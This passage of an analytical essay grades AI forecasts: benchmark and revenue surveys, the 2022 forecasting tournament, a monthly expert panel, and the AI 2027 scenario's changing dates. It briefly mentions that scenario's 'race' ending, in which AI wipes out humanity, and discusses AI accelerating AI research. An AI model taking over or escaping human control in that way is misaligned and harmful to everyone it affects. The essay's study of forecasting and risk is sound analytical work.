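|---|---|---|---|---|
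| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is the level of human experts | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems with answers a computer can check | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
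| Annualised revenue | What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together would earn in a year at their current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents correctly expected a lot of progress. A forecast of no change would have been less accurate in every row, though only slightly for SWE-bench Verified, where it would have missed by nine points instead of seven.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and between 7 and 20 points off on the other three, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the forecasters were mostly right about the benchmarks is a little generous. The best OSWorld score Epoch AI knew of at the time was 66.3%, and a later correction raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasting error on that benchmark.

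The FrontierMath result also involved some luck. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the outcome before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, so the two errors largely cancelled out. The scores are also inexact. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, never measured o3 above 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems.

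Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts. Some of them just wrote that the tasks were hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others were forecasting what AI companies would announce as well as what AI could do. They wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

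A more mechanical method produced similar errors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended the trend in the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It then used the past relationship between those ratings and benchmark scores to forecast scores for January 2026. The forecasts were 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, both within four points of the survey medians, but the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was much lower than the survey's 1.1. The RE-Bench data came from AI agents that nobody had tried hard to optimise, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had also left out the effect of new reasoning models, which use more computation on each answer.

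The respondents weren't typical, since most worked or studied in AI and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That half forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who gave later dates, though the difference could easily be chance. This suggests that the group's accuracy wasn't just optimism that happened to be right that year.

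### How an old figure lowered the revenue forecast

Revenue was almost double the median forecast. The forecasts were low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December the total was about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the baseline that respondents saw. The same multiple of the newer baseline, $6.4 billion, would have given about $22 billion. If respondents did forecast by multiplying the baseline, using the old one lowered the forecast by a factor of about 1.4 and underestimating growth lowered it by another factor of 1.4, so each explains about half of the miss. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from the newer baseline would have given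 only $19 billion, while actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to things AI later achieved.

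| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasts covered clearly defined events only two or three years away, and they were still poor. Vague questions and long time horizons can't fully explain bad AI forecasts.

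The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the experts' advantage on AI may have come partly from knowing the subject and partly from a tendency to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

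Members of the educated public did far worse than the superforecasters or the experts. Their average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual superforecasters and experts couldn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The medians in the AI Digest survey presumably overstate the typical respondent's accuracy for the same reason.

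### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 experts for new forecasts each month and also surveys superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

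Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% at the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% at the end of 2025. Todd says both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

In the October 2026 review, Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Todd judges that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. The panel's own figures support the general conclusion, but some of the errors look smaller in them.

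One forecast concerns METR's task time horizon at an 80% success rate. Todd writes that most people expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is above the public's median but slightly below the other two. The result still suggests the forecasts were too low, because the survey opened on April 20 with a baseline of 1.5 hours and the record doubled before it closed.

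Forecasters also underestimated AI use at work. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the panel had given its members a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The 4% forecast therefore implied that use would double from the baseline, while the actual rise from the revised midpoint was only about 40%. The forecasters may have been wrong about how much people were already using AI, rather than about how fast use would grow.

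Superforecasters no longer seem to be the cautious group on every question. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Since 2025, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had. They had forecast too little progress for several years, so changing their minds was probably sensible, but nobody knows yet whether the revisions were too small or too large.

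### Why adding percentage points goes wrong

Todd blames some of these misses on people underestimating early gains on hard benchmarks. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but people tend to see the first rise as tiny. They then expect a few more points each year and are surprised when the score rises quickly.

Doubling can't go on for ever, since no score can exceed 100%. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, deals with both problems. The usual version assumes steady growth in the odds of success:

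$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks the AI completes. Suppose a score rose from 5% to 10% over the past year. The odds went from 5/95 to 10/90, an increase by a factor of about 2.1. The table shows the results of extending that progress in three ways.

| Years from now | Add 5 points a year | Double the score each year | Multiply the odds by 2.1 each year |
|---|---|---|---|
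| 1 | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | Impossible | 69% |
| 5 | 35% | Impossible | 82% |

The three forecasts are only five points apart after one year, so one year of results might not be enough to tell which method is wrong. After four years, the first forecast is less than half the S-curve's figure.

The scale also affects how bad a miss looks. In the AI Digest survey, the median was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low on OSWorld. The two errors are about equal in odds, each a factor of roughly 1.75, because a point is harder to gain near the top of the curve.

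S-curves introduce their own errors because forecasters have to guess where the curve levels off. Several respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its curve and would soon reach about 90%. Epoch AI found that the models it tested had collectively solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve about as many problems as all of them had.

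### Halfway between two trends

AI progress sped up around 2024. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its earlier rate, and often chose a number about halfway between what the two rates implied. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

Suppose a measure of AI ability used to double every year but has recently started to quadruple every year. After two years, the old trend gives a fourfold increase and the new one a sixteenfold increase. Someone who assumes a rate in between, with the measure tripling every year, will forecast a ninefold increase. But if they think one of the two trends will hold and can't tell which, they should expect an increase near fourfold or near sixteenfold, and consider ninefold one of the less likely results.

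A planner would learn more from two short scenarios, one for each trend, each with a 50% chance. A probability forecast with two peaks would contain the same information, but most surveys ask only for a median or a few percentiles, and a median alone doesn't show the peaks. Writing scenarios first should improve the forecast in this case, as long as the forecaster keeps the probabilities.

### Did the outcomes fall inside the intervals?

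A median can miss badly without the forecaster having been overconfident, provided that they gave a wide enough range. AI Digest let people add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and fewer than half did so. Epoch AI reports what share of these ranges did contain it:

| Question | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
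| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern about AI | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

The average for the five benchmarks is about 81%, almost exactly what it should be. Including revenue and public concern lowers it to about 77%. This looks like very good calibration, especially compared with that of experts asked about energy technologies, who gave ranges that were too narrow.

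This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the roughly 900 ranges were forecasts of only seven outcomes. If everyone had given the same range for revenue, the share containing the outcome would have been either 0% or 100%, however good their judgement was. The share on one question therefore doesn't prove overconfidence (at 58%) or excessive caution (at 87%). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a second survey, which will add another year of results.

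Five of Todd's formal forecasts can be checked so far. Three outcomes fell inside his stated intervals and two fell above them. Five forecasts are too few to support strong conclusions.

A forecast of a date can be well calibrated but too uncertain to be useful. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI surpassed the experts by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date but within the interval. The forecasters were right to be so uncertain, given how little data they had. But an interval of almost eight years is little help to a company deciding when to change its hiring plans.

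### Many misses with one cause

The superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, and all four happened. If the results had been independent, and these had been one person's probabilities, the chance of getting all four would have been

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 32,000. That would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were bad. But the results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and the same improvement raised scores in maths, exams and reading. Suppose that a superforecaster had thought there was a small chance of very fast progress, and that all four results would follow if it came. The chance of getting all four could then have been as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

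One in 43 is still a poor result, and the superforecasters had probably been too pessimistic about AI. But, as with the six energy technologies, the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to several separate ones. The same is true of the longer lists of misses from 2025 and 2026. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose, as did METR's task lengths, as the same few companies trained better reasoning models. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would sometimes have runs of years in which nearly all their AI forecasts were too low or nearly all were too high.

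If each miss were independent, the obvious way to correct for the error would be to raise every AI forecast from now on. If the misses share one cause, the right correction depends on whether that cause will continue, and the past misses don't show whether it will. Raising every forecast would also have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse.

### From a benchmark score to its effects

A correct benchmark forecast can badly mislead someone about what AI will do in the world. RE-Bench, for example, is supposed to measure whether AI can do machine learning research, but its problems are well-defined and give quick feedback. Real researchers work with huge amounts of code and on several tasks at once. The survey's forecast for RE-Bench was almost perfect, but its accuracy doesn't show how much of an AI company's research AI could do.

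The respondents had more trouble with questions about risk. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in several areas of danger, and AI Digest asked how likely each rating was to rise during 2025. The median was 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians' Brier score was 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 for always saying 50%. Three ratings by one company are a tiny sample, but the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts didn't carry over to them. On weapons, many respondents had argued that AI wouldn't invent truly new threats. They were right about that, as far as Epoch AI knows, but the rating rose because a model could also qualify by giving enough help to someone with only basic training.

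The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and grades them itself. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. With half credit for those partly right, predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though the last two categories had only four predictions each. According to the report, the wrong predictions were usually wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which didn't happen within the year but did later.

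Benchmarks are sometimes a better guide than sceptics think. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of the panel members who gave low chances argued that success at the Olympiad and on FrontierMath meant little, because famous open problems need deep new ideas. AI's progress on those tests did carry over to the open problems, much sooner than the median expert expected. Maths may be unusual in this respect, because a computer can often check the answer, which makes it easier to train AI on maths than on business strategy or school reform, where there is no similar check.

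Questions about society are also harder to write. The panel's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But they had asked people to forecast which scenario panel members would choose in 2030, which is slightly different from asking how likely rapid progress is. After critics pointed this out, the Institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

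Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that it hasn't had one. But the AI Digest respondents, who were nearly right about several benchmarks, overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did, slightly more than the year before. They also forecast barely half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Assuming faster progress would have improved their revenue forecast, but would probably have made their forecast of public concern even worse.

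## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' changing dates

Like Kahn and Wiener, the AI Futures Project has published both a scenario and explicit predictions. *AI 2027*, the scenario, appeared in April 2025, and the same people have since given dates, with probabilities, for many of the events in it. People have also checked parts of the scenario against what happened. Together, these provide the closest available comparison of the two methods for AI, although the most important events in the scenario haven't happened yet.

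### A first attempt in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and used to work at OpenAI, wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits it with correctly predicting that AI models would write out their reasoning before answering, that companies would use more computation on each answer, that governments would restrict exports of AI chips, and that single training runs would cost $100 million.

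They also admit that the scenario got many things wrong. For example, Kokotajlo has said that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as he feared. His own team picked out the four successes afterwards, so they are weaker evidence than a score for the whole scenario would be, but those predictions were specific and far from obvious in 2021.

Kokotajlo thinks the 2021 scenario was the easier one to write. In it, he mostly continued existing trends in AI and considered how society would respond. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years, but then AI starts to improve itself and the familiar trends no longer apply.

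### How the team wrote AI 2027

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a situation, and more than 100 people gave feedback. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. In early 2027 AI takes over coding. By the end of that year it has also taken over AI research and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. In the first ending the team wrote, called "race", AI wipes out humanity. They then added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

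AI 2027 has two endings that differ in what people do about superhuman AI, but it arrives in 2027 in both. The endings therefore aren't a scenario set of the kind Shell used, and they wouldn't help a government work out how its plans would fare if superhuman AI didn't arrive until 2035.

Kokotajlo and colleagues described their goal as "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge the scenario as a prediction. They also called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

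### The likeliest path was a fast one

The authors didn't expect events to happen as early as they do in the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median date for rapid self-improvement by AI had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning progress had about an 80% chance of being slower.

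The most likely path is faster than the authors expected, which is common when delays can be long. Suppose a technology needs four steps in sequence, and each has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 months and a 20% chance of taking 24 months. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a total of two years. That path is more likely than any other, but it has only about a 6% chance, and the median total is three and a half years.

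The team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would most likely happen next. One reader warned that the probability of the whole sequence shrinks quickly with each step, and that anyone who forgets this is close to committing the conjunction fallacy.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, helped write the date forecast published with the scenario. But it predicted that superhuman coding would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

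### How readers turned it into a date

Many readers took the year in the scenario's title as its forecast. In late December 2025 the team released the AI Futures Model, a computer model of AI progress, and several newspapers reported that the end of humanity had been delayed. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian report that drew on The Independent, described a "doom timeline" that had moved several years later. 一色 (2026), in the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, treated 2027 as the predicted arrival date and calculated a delay of about four years.

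The AI Futures Project objected to the newspaper coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the new model's output when every input is set to its median, which is a different kind of number and isn't necessarily the median date. The website also showed results based on the inputs of Eli Lifland, another author, and several newspapers reported those results as Kokotajlo's.

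The forecasts still moved later when medians are compared with medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (here, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work) had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were therefore roughly right about the size of the change, although they used the wrong numbers. Their more serious mistake was to suggest that the authors had ever been confident about 2027.

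The authors made this mistake easy. A footnote on the front page mentioned their later medians from the start, but they didn't add a note to the main text until November 2025. They have also been reluctant to rename the scenario. Some readers did treat it as one possibility among many. For example, a writer for the sceptics' website The NESS (2026) found the story as a whole unlikely but its basic elements plausible.

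### The team grades itself

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario. If something took twelve months instead of the predicted six, for example, its pace was 50%.

The team averaged the results by category and got an overall pace of about 65%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered less important than what AI could do.

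This choice changes the implied dates by about seven months. In the story, AI's rapid takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would begin after about 32 months, in December 2027, and at 84%, after 25 months, in May 2027. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, which moved its estimate to mid-2028.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
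|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents that do everyday computer tasks | On sale, but few people use them | The same |

AI 2027 greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose only 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13.

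Progress on METR's task time horizon was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph the team published, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of the model, but the second is a fairer grade for the forecast because readers saw the graph.

The team judged most of the story's qualitative statements to be on track. Specialised coding agents did spread quickly, and one, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. But the team gave verdicts such as "broadly accurate" without a rule for what would have counted as inaccurate. A reader complained that the team had not defined "frequently" when describing how often companies update their models. The team admitted that another passage, on how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true at publication.

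### Other people's grades

Few people outside the team have graded the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, found progress about one month behind the scenario and concluded that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. That was too generous, since no model had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified even by the end of the year. Because the predictions were only four or five months old, even a one-month delay implies progress at about 80% of the scenario's pace.

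In March 2026, a reader of the team's blog used ChatGPT to estimate the pace of AI progress and got 70% of the scenario's pace, give or take ten percentage points. The estimate started from the team's own figure of 65%, so it isn't independent.

A reviewer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, was more critical. He or she argued that the most important part of the story was how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the team had put the pace of this part at just 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was so low mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the beginning of 2025, and that it had grown at roughly the rate they expected over the year. Their explanation is reasonable, but their starting figure was still wrong.

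In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. They had changed the list of predictions, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the scenario had become more accurate. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had mostly been on pace.

They thought the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the section on mid-2026 less so. In the story, China brings its AI companies together in a single national effort, which as far as they knew hadn't happened. OpenBrain also has better security than any real AI company did. The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

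### Three updates in eight months

The team has changed its dates since April 2025 but kept the same story. The clearest series of dates is for the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The table shows the median dates. The figures for April come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
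|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In the first eight months of 2026, both medians moved earlier by about two years. During 2025 the same forecasters had been moving their AGI dates later. Lifland, for example, moved his from 2031 to 2033 and then to 2035.

Medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave ranges with a 10% chance that the date would fall before the range and a 10% chance that it would fall after. Kokotajlo's range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The later ends of their ranges were about 40 years apart, even though their medians differed by only about two years.

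The team published its August forecasts with a clarification that they assumed AI would develop as fast as technically possible. Until then, some authors had assumed this, but the published documentation implied otherwise. Part of the change in the forecasts since 2025 could therefore come from some authors now answering a different question.

### How two inputs move the date by two years

Until August 2026 the model relied mainly on METR's task time horizon. To measure it, METR times human experts on each task. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a required level is

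$$\text{wait} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right).$$

Suppose the present horizon is one hour and an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. That takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling. If one working year (about 2,000 hours) is enough, it takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months per doubling.

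Kokotajlo made both of these changes in April 2026. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered his median for the required horizon from three years to one. In this simple example, the two changes bring the date forward by 25 months. His actual median moved by about a year and a half, because the full model also includes changes in computing power and the effect of AI on AI research.

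| Doubling time | Wait if 2,000 hours are needed | Wait if 6,000 hours are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 38 months | 44 months |
| 4 months | 44 months | 50 months |
| 5.5 months | 60 months | 69 months |
| 7 months | 77 months | 88 months |

All the doubling times in the table are defensible. METR's original estimate was seven months, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports about 3.5 months for recent models. The wait in the bottom right of the table is more than twice as long as the wait in the top left.

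Kokotajlo had new measurements to support the shorter doubling time, but he reduced the required horizon because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic. That may have been good judgement, but the horizon actually required is still unknown.

Even the present horizon is uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A forecast that starts from the first number instead of the second needs over three fewer doublings, which shortens it by almost 14 months if each doubling takes four months, unless the forecaster also raises the requirement. METR had few long tasks to test with, and the upper limit of its estimate for the model was over 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set of tasks was later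 enlarged from 170 to 228.

### Criticism of the timeline model

The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from a blogger called titotal, who examined the model behind the original dates. Titotal's main complaint was that very little evidence supported the model, especially its assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take less time than the one before.

This assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon falls from 44 months to about 27, and the horizon would be infinite after 40 months.

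Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that such a speed-up is plausible, at least for long tasks. An AI that can do 100 years' work on its own probably has most of the skills it needs for 1,000 years' work, while going from one day's work to ten days' may require new ones. Lifland had given the speed-up a 45% chance. They accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but said the model would still put the chance of superhuman coding by the end of 2027 above 10% without any built-in speed-up.

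Titotal also found that a graph the team had shared didn't represent the model's typical results, and that two of its forecasts were inconsistent with each other. The team agreed, paid titotal $500 and corrected the model. Its medians for superhuman coding had by then moved to 2029 and 2030. The team still considered the model the best available for AI timelines and argued that publishing a flawed model lets other people improve it. That is a good reason to publish it, but the best available model can still be unreliable.

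Another reader objected that with so many adjustable inputs, the model mostly reflected its authors' intuitions. Someone else defended it as a check that the authors' story didn't contradict known trends, rather than the source of their beliefs. If that is right, the model's dates deserve about as much trust as the authors' judgement. The original model's output was December 2028, but Lifland gave 2030 as his own median to allow for unknown errors, which seems to have been wise.

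Other critics doubted the time horizon itself. Unlike real research, METR's tasks are well specified and have results that are easy to check. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive, though many people had read it as predicting AGI within five years.

The team accepted part of this criticism, and in August 2026 it added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other extrapolates "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21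 months, so the estimated arrival date is May 2028.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### The surprise of November 2026

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Their main public measure was an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmarks were,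 that ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was uncertain about its overall estimate of a doubling and said it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. From that estimate and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. The same calculation gives about 1.2 with METR's lower figure and 2.6 with its higher one.

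Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive of the authors' forecasts, had put the chance of a speed-up factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%. In *AI 2027*, AI reaches this speed-up about five months later. The part of the scenario graded worst in February was now ahead of schedule.

The authors responded by changing their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

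They used several methods, with these results:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

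The last date moved later when the authors also required the runs to match a slower speed-up in May. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so it is hard to know how much to trust the corrected dates.

It is also unclear how badly the August forecast failed. Nobody observed the factor of 1.7 directly, and if the true figure was 1.2, the low-probability event didn't happen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said its newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

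Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could help others go faster.

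Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures in April and attributed it to models that reason before answering. This gives some separate support to METR's finding that progress has sped up, but not to its estimate of how much AI contributes.

Some people changed their forecasts less than the authors did. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also argued that plans should still work if no such researcher arrives in 2027.

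### Did the story age better than the dates?

There is a good case that AI 2027 held up well. By November 2026, its authors' expectations were closer to the April 2025 scenario than to the dates they had given at the start of 2026. The order of events had mostly held up too, with coding agents improving first and then starting to speed up AI research. Readers who took the scenario seriously would have known to watch for that speed-up, which later led forecasters to revise their predictions.

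But the story includes dates, and 2027 was one of them. If its timing now looks good, that is as much a success for a point forecast as for a scenario. The success is also provisional, because neither the automated coder nor the superhuman AI researcher has arrived, and so far we can only compare old forecasts with new ones. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2031, the dates from January 2026 will look better than those from November.

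The team also judged the scenario by a more lenient standard, describing progress at 65% of the predicted pace as close to being on track. At that pace, a forecaster who predicted an event in 21 months would see it happen after 32 and be eleven months late. Under Mullins's 30% rule for timing errors, a late event counts as a success only if the pace was at least 77%. The February average by category is below that threshold, and the August range includes values on both sides of it.

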